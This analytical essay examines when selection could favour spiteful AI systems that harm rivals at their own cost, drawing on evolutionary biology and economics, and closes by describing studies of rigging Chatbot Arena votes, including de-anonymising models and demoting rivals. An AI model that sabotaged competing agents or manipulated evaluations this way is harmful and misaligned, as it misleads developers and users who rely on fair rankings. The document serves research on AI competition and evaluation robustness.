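# Channels through which AI systems can affect competitors' payoffs

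## Spite, payoffs and selection

Developers, companies and customers compare AI systems and keep the ones that do better. A system can do better than a competitor by improving its own results or by worsening the competitor's. Biologists and economists have long studied spite, which is harming a competitor at a loss to oneself. Whether an AI system can worsen a competitor's results depends on where it works.

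In the first case, two models take the same exam in separate rooms, and the developer keeps the one with the higher mark. Each model would gain if the other did badly, but nothing either one writes can change the other's mark. In the second case, two models run shops that sell the same goods on the same street, and after a month the owner keeps the model that earned more. A price cut in one shop takes customers from the other, and one shop could also buy up the stock of a supplier that both depend on. Both cases rank the models against each other, but only in the second can the models lower each other's results.

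### Basic terms

An agent's *payoff* is what it earns in its task, such as an exam mark, a shop's profit or a share of a deal. *Selection* is any process that keeps, copies, reinforces or deploys some systems or behaviours more than others according to their results. It acts on a *policy*, the rule or trained model that determines how an agent acts. Many agents can share one policy, as when a company puts copies of the same model in charge of a thousand shops. *Selection success* is how much a policy is kept, copied or used as a result of selection, and is the counterpart of biological fitness. Payoff and selection success usually rise and fall together because whoever does the selecting looks at payoffs, but they are different quantities, and much of the confusion about spite comes from treating them as one.

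Two agents are *rivals* if their results are compared during selection. A *channel* is a route by which one agent's action changes another agent's payoff or measured score. The shop and its supplier have a channel, because hard bargaining by the shop cuts the supplier's income, but they are not rivals. The two exam candidates are rivals although they never meet. They have no channel between them, but the examiner could accidentally create one by letting both models save their answers in one shared folder.

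Selection can also be *relative*, as when a developer keeps the better of two models, or *absolute*, as when a developer keeps every model that scores above 80. A rival's failure improves a model's chance of being kept only when selection is relative.

### How selection acts on AI systems

The earliest form of selection happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's behaviour and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what models pursue, describes this as selection among the computations ina network that influence its actions. A computation is "selected" when it gains influence over the model's behaviour, even if no model or company is eliminated.

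Developers then test versions of a model, release some, and retrain or drop the rest. According to the same essay, this second stage of selection can work against the first, because developers may not release a model if testers notice a habit that earned reward in training.

Customers choose among AI models after release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares training to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the evolutionary forces that decide which organisms survive and reproduce. According to *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), high-scoring models attract more use and so leave more descendants, because developers build new models from old ones by further training, by reusing data and by carrying over a design.

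*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong selection can be when agents have no channel for affecting each other's payoffs. The experiment used populations of twenty language-model agents, which answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they wrote. The experimenters replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

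Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second, where average output also dropped from 309 tokens to 160. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, the whole final population descended from a single founder. The twenty agents were rivals, because a place in the top five depended on what the others earned, but no agent could change another's balance. An agent prompted to sabotage its rivals would have had no way to do so, and in the token market it would have cost the agent money to write out a plot.

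### Four things called spite

Everyday speech applies the word "spiteful" to several kinds of harm between competitors, and they need keeping apart.

Some harm is a by-product of competing. A shop that bakes better bread takes its neighbour's customers, but it would bake the same bread if it had no neighbour. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), a guide to the vocabulary of social evolution, makes the same distinction for benefits. It reserves "cooperation" for behaviour that selection favours at least partly because of its effect on the recipient, so an elephant producing dung that beetles eat does not count. The same test works for harm. An investigator can ask whether the behaviour would have persisted had the rival lost nothing, which suits software well because it doesn't require guessing at motives.

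Harm done for gain passes that test but leaves the actor richer. For example, a shop that posts false reviews of its neighbour profits when the neighbour's customers switch to it. Ordinary ruthlessness explains this behaviour without a theory of spite.

From here on, a *spiteful act* means one that lowers the actor's own payoff in order to lower another's. *Spite and Development* (Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade, 2008) cites a study of more than 2,000 people in the Netherlands in which 12 to 13% were willing to pay to increase inequality. They preferred 480 for themselves and 80 for another person to a split of 540 and 280, so they gave up 60 to take away 200. In another experiment it describes, players could pay into a common pot and afterwards pay to punish one another. About 13% contributed nothing and then punished those who had contributed. This behaviour vanished when each dollar spent on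 punishment removed only one dollar from the target. That fits the view that the punishers wanted to get ahead of their targets, since one-for-one punishment lowers both payoffs equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

The frequency of spiteful acts is less certain. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) object in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* that many experiments let participants choose only between doing harm and doing nothing. When they let 346 people pay to raise or lower a partner's score, participants tended overall to be generous.

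The last of the four is a *spiteful disposition*, a tendency to value another agent's loss for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite this way for AI systems and includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. An AI can have the disposition without ever having occasion to act on it, and can also commit the act without having the disposition. For example, a model that sells at a loss until a competitor closes may value only next year's profit.

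Researchers can at least ask people why they chose to reduce someone else's payoff. In an experiment in Uttar Pradesh, India, Fehr and colleagues let a third party pay to fine a player who had just shared money fairly with a partner. Between 61 and 73% of the third parties did so, depending on the players' castes, and many explained afterwards that they wanted the other player to lose or enjoyed imposing a loss. A model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence, but its motives matter in practice. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection in training, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

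### Payoff and fitness

Economists define spite by payoff and biologists by fitness, so they can classify the same act differently. Suppose two shops are on course to earn 100 and 105 this month, and their owner will keep the model that runs the higher-earning shop. The first shop spends 10 on jamming the second's card terminal. The second loses 30, but none of its lost customers switch to the first. The shops therefore earn 90 and 75, and the owner keeps the first shop's model. An economist would call the jamming spiteful, because it cost the first shop money and brought none in. A biologist would call it selfish, because it raised the model's selection success. If the owner had instead kept any model whose shop earned more than 95, the jamming would have caused the first shop's model to be dropped.

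*Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) shows such behaviour spreading in a mathematical model. It uses the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource, worth 1 unit in the paper's example. Two doves share it and get ½ each. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each has an expected payoff of −½. An animal that meets a hawk can give way, which leaves it with 0 and the hawk with 1. Fighting instead lowers its own expected payoff by ½ and the hawk's by 1½.

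In the standard model of evolution, a type spreads when its average payoff exceeds the population's average, and hawks stop spreading once they make up half the population. Morgan and Steiglitz changed only the replacement rule, so that who replaces whom depends on the two contestants' payoffs in each contest. Hawks then take over completely, because a hawk always earns more than the dove it meets, even though hawks earn less than doves on average once they exceed half the population.

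Morgan and Steiglitz call this spite, but Patel, West and Biernaskie would not. Their paper, *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, measures fitness by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood, which can differ from the number produced. An animal that holds a larger territory than it needs produces fewer young, but those young then face less competition for space. Once that benefit is counted, holding the oversized territory is selfish. Their models imply that indiscriminate harm can evolve only when it brings the actor a benefit of this kind. The benefit is largest in small groups, such as two shops on a street, because the actor makes up a bigger share of those who gain from the reduced competition.

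These biologists reserve the word "spite" for a rarer case, in which the harm falls on individuals genetically less similar to the actor than the bystanders who profit. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, give the example of fire ant workers with a certain gene variant that kill queens lacking it. The workers are sterile and gain no offspring, but the variant can spread. An AI counterpart would be one running copy of a model that ruins both itself and a competitor's agent, while other copies of the same model gain the customers. Most supposed cases in animals look more like the card terminal. Foster and colleagues reviewed behaviours that researchers had called spiteful, including vervet monkeys destroying a competitor's food source, and judged that the actor probably benefits because it spends energy but gains a competitive edge.

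Biologists do not all agree on which effects to count when classifying an act as spiteful. Krupp, in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, would count the primary effects on the actor and the immediate recipient, and leave out the later relief from competition. By that rule the oversized territory can still count as spiteful, which puts Krupp close to the economists. "Weak spite" also has two meanings. Foster and colleagues use it for harm that does not lower the actor's fitness, while *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* uses it for harm that raises the actor's fitness.

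The payoff definition is more practical for AI systems. An observer can measure a score or a profit as soon as the task ends, but can measure selection success only after a developer or a market has chosen. The payoff definition also leaves open whether an act that lowered a system's own payoff was eventually rewarded, which is the question to investigate.

### Selected and acquired

The thesis to test is that selection can favour spite only where an agent's actions can affect its rivals' outcomes. In the exam-room example, a model that gave up marks trying to hurt the other candidate would only lower its own score and be eliminated sooner. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that selecting systems on performance relative to others could favour traits such as spitefulness. The thesis adds the requirement that systems have a channel through which they can affect each other's results.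 It would be refuted by a setting where no such channel existed, yet behaviour that sacrificed a system's own performance to harm others still spread because of that harm.

Macé and colleagues list four ways in which training might produce a spiteful system. Spite might work as a deterrent, since others give way to an agent known to retaliate even when doing so harms itself. It might be a direct proxy for a high score wherever hurting others improves one's rank. A model might also learn spite from human behaviour, or develop it by wrongly generalising something it learned in another situation. Macé and colleagues describe all four as selection, but this section calls spite "selected" only when it arises because harming others, or threatening to, improves the system's own payoff. Only deterrence and rank meet this definition, and both require a channel through which the system can affect others.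 A model could acquire spite through imitation or faulty generalisation even if it had always worked alone.

An investigator who finds a spiteful model therefore learns little about where the spite came from. Pilgrim and colleagues faced the same difficulty with accuracy, so they added a third condition in which they removed agents and copied prompts at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but they could not rule out that rewording the prompts favours careful arithmetic by itself. A claim that selection produced spite needs the same kind of control, with the same agents and copying but with survival no longer dependent on which agents did better.

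## When harming a rival helps an agent to be selected

The thesis can be written as a condition on three quantities, which an investigator can check with numbers. The cost *c* is the amount by which an act lowers the actor's own payoff. The reach *h* is the amount by which it lowers a given rival's payoff. The comparison weight *k* is how much of its own payoff an agent could give up per unit that rival loses without lowering its selection success.

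### The condition

Suppose selection acts on an agent's payoff minus k times the payoff of each rival:

score = own payoff − (k₁ × rival 1's payoff + k₂ × rival 2's payoff + …)

A harmful act lowers the actor's own payoff by c. It also lowers the first rival's payoff by h₁, which raises the actor's score by k₁h₁, and likewise for the other rivals. Selection favours the act when

k₁h₁ + k₂h₂ + … > c

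The jammed card terminal fits this formula. When the owner compared the two shops directly, k was 1, so the jamming gained 30 − 10 = 20. Under the rule that kept any model earning more than 95, k was 0, so the jamming only lost 10. For the two exam candidates, k is 1 but h is 0.

Selection therefore favours costly harm only if k and h are both positive for the same rival. For example, a shop that squeezes a supplier at a loss gains nothing against a rival in another city, unless the rival buys from the same supplier. Some of the harm then passes on to the rival, so h is no longer zero.

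The cost c must be net of any later benefits from the act. Deterrence, which Macé and colleagues list as one origin of spite, works by making c negative over time. Selection can therefore favour a habit of retaliating even when k is zero. The agent still needs a channel for harming others, because they won't give way if it cannot hurt them.

The Hawk–Dove contests of Morgan and Steiglitz are another example. Their replacement rule made k equal to 1, so fighting a hawk produced a net gain of 1½ − ½ = 1. In the standard model, an animal's success depends on its payoff relative to the average of a very large population, which one fight barely changes. There k is effectively 0, so fighting a hawk is a loss once hawks are common.

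### More than two rivals

Developers often compare more than two agents. If selection among n agents depends on the gap between an agent's payoff and the average payoff of the others, lowering one rival's payoff by one unit widens that gap by k = 1/(n − 1). Including the agent's own payoff in the average shrinks every gap by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

Suppose an act lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and one rival's by 3. Among three agents k is ½, so the actor gains ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 relative to its rivals' average. Among eleven agents k is 0.1, and the actor loses 0.7 by the same measure. If the act instead takes 3 from each of the ten rivals, and the actor's payoff still falls by only 1, its relative gain is 10 × 0.1 × 3 − 1 = 2. The gain would also be 2 among a thousand agents. Adding agents therefore reduces the advantage of harming a single rival, but not the advantage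 of using a channel that harms every rival.

Economists and biologists reached the same result by studying which behaviour is stable. An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that no rare alternative can displace once everybody uses it. The original definition assumed an infinite population. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extends it to finite populations and shows that a player using the stable strategy acts partly to lower its competitors' payoffs. The tendency strengthens as the population shrinks. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) attributes this tendency to players behaving as though each were trying to maximise the difference between its own payoff and the average of everyone else's. They need not understand or intend this, as long as people copy whatever does better than average.

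Ireland also distinguishes the competitors an agent can affect from those it can't. Firms may compete in many separate markets, while each firm observes the results in all of them. A firm's behaviour affects payoffs only in its own market, so the weight on harm depends on the fraction of all competitors in that market. With eleven agents and the numbers above, an act that takes 3 from each of three rivals loses 0.1, while one that takes 3 from each of four gains 0.2. As the number of separate markets grows, the stable strategy approaches ordinary profit-seeking. Ireland applies this to firms that choose how much to produce, a case that falls under the market channel.

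An agent can beat the average and still lose money. Ireland gives an example with two markets of two firms each. A firm tries something new and earns −1, its direct competitor earns −10, and the two firms in the other market earn 2 each. The innovator has beaten the average of the others, which is −2, so the formal criterion lets its strategy spread. Ireland doubts that the profitable firms would copy a bankrupt one, and proposes counting only innovations that at least break even. Some methods of selecting AI agents already include such a minimum. The arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues removed bankrupt agents, so an agent that bankrupted itself to harm the others could not have had its prompt copied.

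### When only the top places count

In the many contests that reward only the best, the comparison weight depends on where each agent stands. In general, the weight k on a given rival is how much one more unit for that rival lowers an agent's chance of selection, divided by how much one more unit for the agent raises it. If selection depends only on the gaps between payoffs, adding the same amount to every payoff changes no agent's chance, so the weights on all the rivals add up to 1. If eleven agents are evenly matched and luck decides the order, each rival has a weight of a tenth, as before. If the order is already fairly clear, nearly all the weight falls on the rivals close to the cutoff for selection.

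Suppose the owner of eleven shops will keep only the model from the shop that earns the most. One shop is on course for 91, another for 90, and the other nine for 70 or less. The second-place shop has a weight of about 1 on the leader and about 0 on the others. If it spends 1 to take 3 from the leader, it wins by 89 to 88, whereas the same attack on a shop at the bottom would only waste money. An agent that knows the standings can therefore avoid the dilution that made harm unprofitable among eleven. But the weight of 1 holds only when the gap is small. If the leader had been on course for 95, it would still have won by 92 to 89 after the attack.

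An attack that harms both the attacker and its rival can let a bystander win. If the attack leaves the attacker at 89 and the rival at 88, a third shop on course for 89.5 wins. The attacker has moved from 0.25 below the average of the other two shops to 0.25 above it, so the attack would have been worthwhile under a rule based on that average.

When several places are available, which rival is worth harming depends on the size of the harm. If the owner keeps five agents, the one in sixth place needs to overtake only the fifth, so a small harm helps only against that rival. A harm large enough to ruin a rival's shop works equally well against any of the top five, because each departure opens a place.

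Customers may instead divide their business among agents in proportion to results. An agent's weight on each rival is then its own payoff divided by the combined payoff of all the other agents. An agent with half the total has a weight of 1, and an agent with a tenth has a weight of one ninth. Spending 1 to reduce a competitor's payoff by 3 would therefore raise the larger agent's share, but the smaller agent would lower its own share by doing the same. Under proportional selection, the dominant agent has the most to gain from costly harm.

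### Which policy gains

Selection passes on policies, so costly harm spreads only if it benefits the policy that caused it. Suppose five shops run model A and five run model B, and the owner keeps the model whose shops earn more on average. Each A shop pays 1 to take 3 from another shop.

| Victims of the A shops | Change in A's average | Change in B's average | A's gain on B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
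| Only B shops | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Any of the other nine, at random | −2.33 | −1.67 | −0.67 |
| Only other A shops | −4 | 0 | −4 |

An A shop that harms another A shop may rise in a ranking of shops, but its model bears both the cost c and the damage h. Harming shops at random fails here because four of the nine possible victims run the same model as the attacker. A's gain on B is then always h/(n − 1) − c, however the n = 10 shops are divided between the models. This is slightly better than losing c outright, but only because no shop picks itself as a victim.

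For harmful behavior to carry over, the owner also has to copy whatever caused it. Suppose the A shops were aggressive because of their manager's prompt, and the owner then copies model A to new shops with new prompts. The aggression may have won the contest for A, but it does not carry over to the new shops because the old prompt was not copied.

Training can work differently from selection between whole models, since reinforcement acts on behaviours within a single model. If a training program scores two copies of a model against each other, it may reinforce whatever the higher-scoring copy did, including hindering the other. Harm to copies could then become more common during training, even though it would put the model at a disadvantage when whole models are later compared.

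### Negative relatedness

Biologists worked out this logic for genes. W. D. Hamilton, the evolutionary theorist who explained how self-sacrifice can evolve among relatives, showed in the 1960s that selection favours a costly act when

R × B > C

where C is the cost to the actor's reproduction, B is the benefit to the recipient's, and R is the relatedness between them. For altruism B and R are both positive. For spite B is negative, since the recipient loses, so the rule can hold only if R is negative too. As Foster and colleagues recount, Hamilton first thought that selection could never favour spite, and changed his mind in 1970 after discussions with George Price.

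Gardner (2004) explains in the doctoral thesis *Developments in the theory of social evolution* that relatedness can be negative because it compares the recipient with the population, whereas a probability of sharing a gene through common descent could not be negative. A recipient is positively related to the actor if it carries the actor's genes more often than the average member of the population, and negatively related if it carries them less often. Harming a negatively related individual raises the average frequency of the actor's genes because it removes an individual that carries them less often than average.

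The actor belongs to the population, so everyone else is less like the actor than average. In Gardner's calculation, an individual in a population of N has a relatedness of 1 to itself and an average relatedness of R to the other N − 1 members. Its average relatedness to the whole population, itself included, must be zero, so R = −1/(N − 1). R is −½ with three individuals and −0.1 with eleven. These are the comparison weights from the shops example with the sign reversed.

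Relatedness between attacker and victim becomes much more negative if the attacker can pick out those who lack its genes. For a gene variant like the one in fire ants, Foster and colleagues calculate a relatedness of −0.25 if a fifth of the population has the variant and −4 if four fifths have it. Hamilton showed that the variant spreads only once its frequency exceeds C/(C + H), where C is the attacker's loss and H is the victim's. If the attacker loses 1 and the victim loses 3, the threshold is a quarter. The same threshold applies when model A's shops attack only B shops, so A loses by the policy if it has fewer than a quarter of the shops and gains if it has more. A newly introduced model would therefore be less able than an established one to spread by attacking individual competitors at a loss to itself.

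Hamilton doubted that spite mattered much in nature. Populations small enough for strong negative relatedness tend to die out, and he called spite the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree".

### When unlike types meet

A large population can also favour spite if harmful agents tend to meet agents of the other type. Suppose one type is peaceful and the other gives up c of its own payoff to reduce the payoff of whomever it meets by h. With probability r an agent meets the opposite type, and otherwise it meets someone at random. The probability of meeting a harmful agent is then higher by r for peaceful agents than for harmful ones, so the harmful type does better when r × h > c. If c is 1 and h is 3, r must exceed one third. A finite population of n agents has a small bias of this kind, equal to 1/(n − 1), even under random mixing, because no agent can meet itself.

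Agents can create such a pattern by choosing their partners. In computer simulations of the game, fifty agents learned from their past payoffs whom to visit and occasionally copied a more successful agent's behaviour. All of them learned to visit peaceful agents and avoid harmful ones. Because others avoided them, harmful agents mostly met the peaceful partners they chose to visit, and these meetings gave them high payoffs. Peaceful agents received visits from both types. When the harm was large enough relative to the cost, the harmful type's average payoff per meeting exceeded the peaceful type's, and harmful behaviour spread to the whole population, even though unlike types did not meet unusually often when averaged over all agents.

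Spite spread when agents copied those with the highest payoff per meeting, but quickly died out when they copied those with the highest total payoff, because harmful agents had fewer meetings. An owner who ranks shop models by profit per transaction could similarly overlook the customers and suppliers that a model has driven away. The simulations show only that spite can spread through this process. The learning that drives it is absent in deployments where a scheduler assigns partners or agents cannot recognise one another.

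### The scale of competition

Hamilton's doubts rested on populations being large. In *Spite and the scale of competition*, Gardner and West (2004) argued that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had assumed, because competition is often local. A species may have millions of members while each competes with only a few for food or a mate. In his thesis, which includes the same analysis, Gardner measures an individual's success against a mixture of the local and global averages, where *a* is the share of competition that is local. When *a* is 0, success depends on an individual's output relative to the whole population. Spiteful individuals then do badly, since they lower their own output and that of the group around them. When *a* is 1, success depends only on output relative to the group, and an individual can gain an advantage by losing less than its neighbours.

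For AI agents, the relevant number is likewise how many rivals an agent is compared with when selection is decided. A model might serve a million customers alongside thousands of other agents, but if its owner compares it with only one rival model, k is 1. A developer who instead compares the total output of whole groups penalises a model whose agents harm others in their group.

Gardner applies the idea to bacteria that make *bacteriocins*, toxins that kill other strains of the same species. The producer's close relatives are immune. The producer's relatedness to its victims is −aq/(1 − aq), where a is the share of competition that is local and q is the share of the local group that belongs to the producer's strain. When half the group is kin, relatedness is −1 if all competition is local, −⅓ if half is, and 0 if none is.

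Gardner also predicts that spite is most common at intermediate levels of kinship. A strain that makes up a tiny part of its group gains little from killing a neighbour, because unrelated bacteria take most of the space this frees, while a strain that fills the whole group has no rivals to kill. A developer could look for the same pattern by varying the share of agents that run one model. The model should have little to gain from costly attacks when it has very few copies or when all the agents around it are copies.

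Under local competition, some animals give up reproducing to kill rivals. Certain parasitic wasps lay a male and a female egg in a caterpillar, and each egg divides into a brood of identical siblings. Some of the larvae develop early, never reproduce, and kill siblings of the opposite sex. The caterpillar can feed only a limited number of wasps, so killing some leaves more food for the killer's identical siblings.

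### An experiment with bacteria

In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) varied reach and comparison separately in live populations of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people. One of their two strains made a toxin that the other was sensitive to. Making the toxin slows the producer's growth, and a cell probably has to burst to release it.

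The researchers first checked that the toxin explained the difference between the strains. The sensitive strain outgrew the producer when each was grown alone, but the producer had a very large advantage when the two shared a tube in equal numbers. A mutant of the producer that lacked the toxin had no advantage in a shared tube, and it grew about as well as the sensitive strain. The producer could also increase when it started at 1% of the mixture, but at the lowest frequencies, making the toxin hindered it more than killing so few competitors helped it.

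In the main experiment, each population consisted of six tubes, and the strains began in equal numbers overall. In half the treatments, each tube started from a single colony, so it contained only producers or only sensitive bacteria. In the other half, the researchers put both strains in every tube at the start and founded each later tube from two colonies. They also varied the competition between tubes. For global competition, they mixed all six tubes before drawing colonies for the next round, so a tube with more growth contributed more. For local competition, they spread each tube's contents on its own plate and drew colonies from plates chosen at random, so growing in a productive tube brought no advantage. They repeated this for five transfers and ran the whole experiment six times.

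| | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| One colony per tube | Sensitive strain took over every population | No significant change from half and half |
| Two colonies per tube | Producers gained | Producers gained |

The top left treatment corresponds to the exam room example. The toxin never reached a sensitive cell, and the burden of making it eliminated the producers in all six populations. Under local competition, the single-colony tubes served as a control because each tube contained only one strain and had the same chance of contributing. Across the experiment, producers did significantly better under local than global competition, but whether the strains shared a tube made a much larger difference.

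Producers also gained under global competition, which Inglis and colleagues explain with a mathematical model of tubes founded by two cells. Under fully local competition, a strain competes only with its tube-mate, so k is 1 and selection favors the toxin whenever it harms the tube-mate more than making it harms the producer. Under global competition, the harm to the tube-mate multiplied by the producers' share of the whole population must exceed the harm to the producer. Producers started at half the population, so the toxin had to do just over twice as much harm to the tube-mate as to the producer, and it was far more lethal than that. The model implies that the scale of competition would have mattered more if producers had been rare in the wider population.

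The experiment is good evidence for both halves of the condition, because the researchers changed each while holding the other fixed. It is weaker evidence about how the harmful behaviour originates, because the producing strain already had a toxin, immunity to it and a way of sparing its own kind. The researchers tested only whether selection would keep these traits. A language model would have to acquire a comparable behaviour before selection could keep it.

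### Selfishness or spite

Several of these results depend on harm that the actor directs at whoever is nearby, which Patel and colleagues class as selfish. Their argument assumes a fixed number of places in the next generation, so if an act takes places from some individuals, others must gain them. Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter make the same point in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, using a population of four adults and four places for their young. A grey adult can sacrifice one offspring either to destroy a white adult's brood or to help another grey adult raise more young. Either way, the next generation contains more grey and fewer white individuals, so any act that is spiteful towards one group is also altruistic towards another.

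Patel and colleagues therefore divide the population into the actor, its victims and the bystanders who benefit. If the actor chooses victims at random, they are on average as closely related to it as the bystanders are, so moving places from victims to bystanders does not help spread the actor's genes. Only places gained by the actor or its offspring can then make up for the fitness the actor loses by causing harm. On this view, −1/(N − 1) arises because earlier authors counted the actor among its own bystanders, so a benefit to the actor looked like a benefit to its relatives.

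For example, three shops each earn 10, and their owner will divide future business in proportion to earnings. One shop spends 1 to reduce another's earnings by 3, which leaves payoffs of 9, 7 and 10. The attacker's share of the business rises from 33.3% to 34.6%, but the third shop's share rises to 38.5%, even though it spent nothing. For this reason, Patel and colleagues compare indiscriminate harm to a public good.

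Gardner had defended the opposite classification against a similar complaint that Robert Boyd made in 1982. Gardner's calculation measures relatedness against the average competitor. This already accounts for the relief from competition, so the relief does not make the act selfish. West co-authored both the 2004 paper and the later objection. According to Foster and colleagues, Hamilton also classed male bower birds that wreck other males' bowers as selfish. He did the same for mosquito larvae that kill their neighbours without eating them just before turning into pupae, because a helpless pupa is safer with no larvae around.

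For AI systems, the dispute changes only the label. The shop's attack is spiteful if judged by payoff and selfish if judged by fitness, but the condition for selecting it is the same. Patel and colleagues show this by recalculating an older model of animals that hold oversized territories. Both ways of dividing up the effects predict the same territory size, which halves when the population doubles. In both calculations, harm that also hurts the actor cannot spread where the actor has no effect on its competitors.

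The objection does add a prediction about which agents are harmed. If harm is favoured because it reduces competition, the actor doesn't need to recognise anyone, and the harm should fade as the number of competitors grows. Patel and colleagues point to male fig wasps, which fight over females inside a fig and fight much harder when there are few males. Harm that is favoured because it helps copies elsewhere can persist in large groups, but the actor must be able to tell copies from others. An investigator could therefore run a harmful model among three agents and then among thirty, and could replace some of its competitors with copies of itself. If the attacks fade in the larger group and fall on copies as often as on others, reduced competition is the more likely explanation. If the model spares its copies and keeps attacking the others, it must have some way of recognising them, such as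 a name, a style of writing or a shared password.

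## Models scored separately, by votes or by judges

In many benchmarks, each model answers the same fixed questions in its own environment, a program scores the answers, and a developer ranks the models by score.

### Fixed tests

As with the two exam candidates, the ranking makes k positive but h is zero, so a model cannot gain from an act that lowers its own score by even one mark. It can overtake a rival only by answering more questions correctly, so the policy that maximizes its score also gives it the best rank.

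There is a small exception when only first place counts. A model that is likely to lose may improve its chance of winning by making a risky guess where a cautious answer would earn partial marks. This can lower its own expected score, but it doesn't lower its rivals' scores.

The same applies to training that compares separately sampled attempts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, a model wrote eight answers to each prompt and earned reward for those that won pairwise comparisons, but no answer could make another one worse. All of this assumes that the environments stay separate, and a shared folder or an open network connection can break that separation.

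### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Some leaderboards have no answer key and rely on people's preferences. The best known is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings.

The Elo system, which comes from chess, is the simplest way to do this. Before A meets B, a formula gives A's expected result from the two ratings:

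E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After the vote, A's rating changes by K × (S − E). S is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the constant K (unrelated to the comparison weight k) limits how far one result can move a rating. If the ratings are equal, E is ½, so with K = 32 the winner gains 32 × (1 − ½) = 16 points and the loser loses 16. If A had started 400 points ahead, a win would have raised its rating by only about 3 points and a loss would have lowered it by about 29.

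Chatbot Arena started with Elo updates like these and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, as Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. This model gives each competitor a strength θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A program then finds the model strengths that make the whole record of votes most likely. The order of the votes no longer matters, and no fixed number of points passes from loser to winner. Arena's *FAQ* describes the same method, with an extension that adjusts for differences in style, and the company has published its code as *Arena-Rank*. People still speak of Elo scores partly because the site converts the results to Elo's scale, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

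Under either method, one model's win lowers its opponent's rating, so h is no longer zero. But a model that only writes its own answer still cannot harm its opponent separately from winning, because each vote has a single outcome and whatever makes the opponent lose makes the model win. Even an answer that warned voters against the other model would lower that model's rating only by winning the vote. In the Elo example, h is 16 and the cost c is −16, so the model gains as much as its opponent loses. If the model spoiled its own answer, it would lose points to its opponent.

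Losing on purpose to a weak opponent in order to hurt a third model also fails. In a Bradley–Terry fit, changing a vote shifts the scores of the two models in that battle the most, in opposite directions, and every other model's score shifts by an amount in between. The deliberate loser therefore falls relative to every other model on the leaderboard.

### Influence over the votes

A voter has more options than a model that can only answer. Suppose A is just behind B, and a visitor who wants A to rise sees a battle between B and a much weaker model, C. If the visitor votes for C, B's score drops the most, C's rises the most and the change in A's falls in between, so A gains on B without taking part in the battle. C also gains on A, but this doesn't matter if C is far below.

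Min and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation built from about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. Some attackers voted dishonestly only when the favoured model appeared. This method is slow because a given model takes part in about 1% of battles on a site with 190 models. Other attackers manipulated every vote they cast. When the attackers knew which models they were looking at, 20,000 votes raised the favoured models by about four places on average with the first method and about ten with the second.

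The best evidence for a channel comes from a version in which the favoured model never appeared in the new battles. Attackers who waited for it to appear failed to raise its rank, and sometimes it even fell. Attackers who manipulated every vote still raised it by five or six places, entirely by changing other models' ratings.

On the real site the models are anonymous, so an attacker must first recognise them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that this is easy. Classifiers that used little more than word counts could identify whether a reply came from a given model with over 95% accuracy for most of the models they tried. The researchers then simulated attacks on the top of the leaderboard. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes and about 45,000 prompts, because the attacker had to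 keep prompting until the right model appeared. Pushing the leader down to second took 557 votes and about 35,000 prompts. A supporter of the runner-up would therefore have needed less effort to attack the leader than to promote the runner-up. This result covers only one pair of models, and the leader's rating was probably easier to move because the leader had fewer votes on record.

*InterPol* (2026) simulates an attack that deliberately harms rival models. The attacker votes for its favoured model whenever that model appears, and otherwise votes against any of the three top-ranked models it recognises.

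When the leading models are close, very few votes can change which one ranks first. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing three of the 57,477 votes in a record covering 64 models, or adding nine new ones, changed the model in first place. However, their method used the whole record to choose those votes, and a visitor to the site cannot choose which models to compare. The number of changes needed also rose about thirteenfold on average across their datasets when they required the overtaking model to lead by more than the margin of error.

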